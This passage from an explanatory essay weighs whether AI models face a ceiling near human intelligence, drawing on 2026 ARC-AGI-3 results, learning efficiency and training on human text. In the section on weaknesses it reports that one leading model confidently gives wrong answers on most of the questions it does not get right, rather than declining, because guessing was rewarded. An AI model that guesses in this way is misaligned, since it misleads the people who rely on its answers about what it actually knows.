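In the standard arrangement, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, software from the model's developer also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the first arrangement and 99.9 percent in the second. The latest results, from December 2026, are in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

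| Model | Standard arrangement | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard arrangement is fairer for comparing one company's model with another's, but the second is fairer for comparing models with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard arrangement. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, so much of the models' apparent weakness at learning came from losing their reasoning between moves.

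With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7 percent fewer actions on average, so a typical player needed roughly twice as many. Typical people are therefore below the limit of learning efficiency, at least on games of this kind. The best players may be much closer to the limit. The model's training may also have given it useful expectations about games, which count as built-in knowledge under Chollet's definition. However, the designers tried to make the games depend only on very basic concepts.

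ARC Prize's figures also show that thinking can replace experience, as it did in the Battleship experiment. In the standard arrangement, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less overall because the model needed far fewer actions, although it thought longer about each one.

The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

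### Where the models still do badly

Leading models often guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly, and declined to answer the rest. In the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4 percent. A model that gains a point for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one should always guess, so the difference between the two models probably reflects what their developers rewarded.

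Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. Models also don't keep learning from their work the way an employee does. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

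None of this is good evidence for a ceiling at the human level, which would stop machines from getting much better than people but would not make them worse. These weaknesses fit better with Kelly's view that minds are mixtures of separate abilities, since the same model can be much better than us at one and worse at another.

Clifford Sosin raises a more relevant objection in a passage that Noahpinion quotes. He suggests talking to a leading model for an hour and then to one's ten smartest friends, and expects the model to seem smarter, but only incrementally. However, a conversation may be a poor way to measure a large difference in intelligence. A chess beginner loses to both a grandmaster and the best program, and could not tell from the games that the program is hundreds of rating points stronger.

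### The effect of learning from people

Training on human text is another reason to expect AI conversation to stay near the human level. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text that people wrote. If nine in ten writers make the same mistake, the model is more accurate when it predicts that mistake. This training rewards the model for matching people, as it did the Go network that learned to predict experts' moves.

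A model that imitates people can sometimes do better than they do. Suppose three doctors each make the right diagnosis 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 78 percent of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would beat each of them. But copying the majority would not let it find a diagnosis that no doctor had ever considered.

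Developers can get past this by training the model further on tasks with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. This works well for mathematics and programming. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can check a million attempts. Gautam Mukunda observes in News India Times that the fields AI has changed most have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers.

The models have surpassed people by the most where they can learn from results, and have stayed closest to human level where they learn mainly from what people write and approve. This pattern would be expected if human text were holding the models back, but also if most problems outside mathematics left little room to improve on human experts, because fields without quick checks tend to be those where chance matters most. The near-tie between AI systems and professional forecasters fits both explanations.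 Training a system for years on the outcomes of events, with no reward for agreeing with human forecasts, would help to distinguish between them.

The mathematical results are strong evidence against a general ceiling near the human level, because such a ceiling would apply to mathematics too. They are much weaker evidence against a ceiling on judgement or persuasion, which nobody can test as well.

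### What the companies were selecting for

AI companies do not select for intelligence alone. They also want models that are cheap to run, safe and pleasant to use, and will sacrifice some ability for these qualities. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. After GPT-6.2 came out, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to prioritize making later models nicer to work with. A developer who cared only about cognitive performance might already have built a more intelligent model with the same computers.

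However, these models started with a large body of human writing, which no population of animals or simple programs would have. AlphaGo Zero was closer to what the breeder has in mind because it was trained only to win, but it could only play Go.
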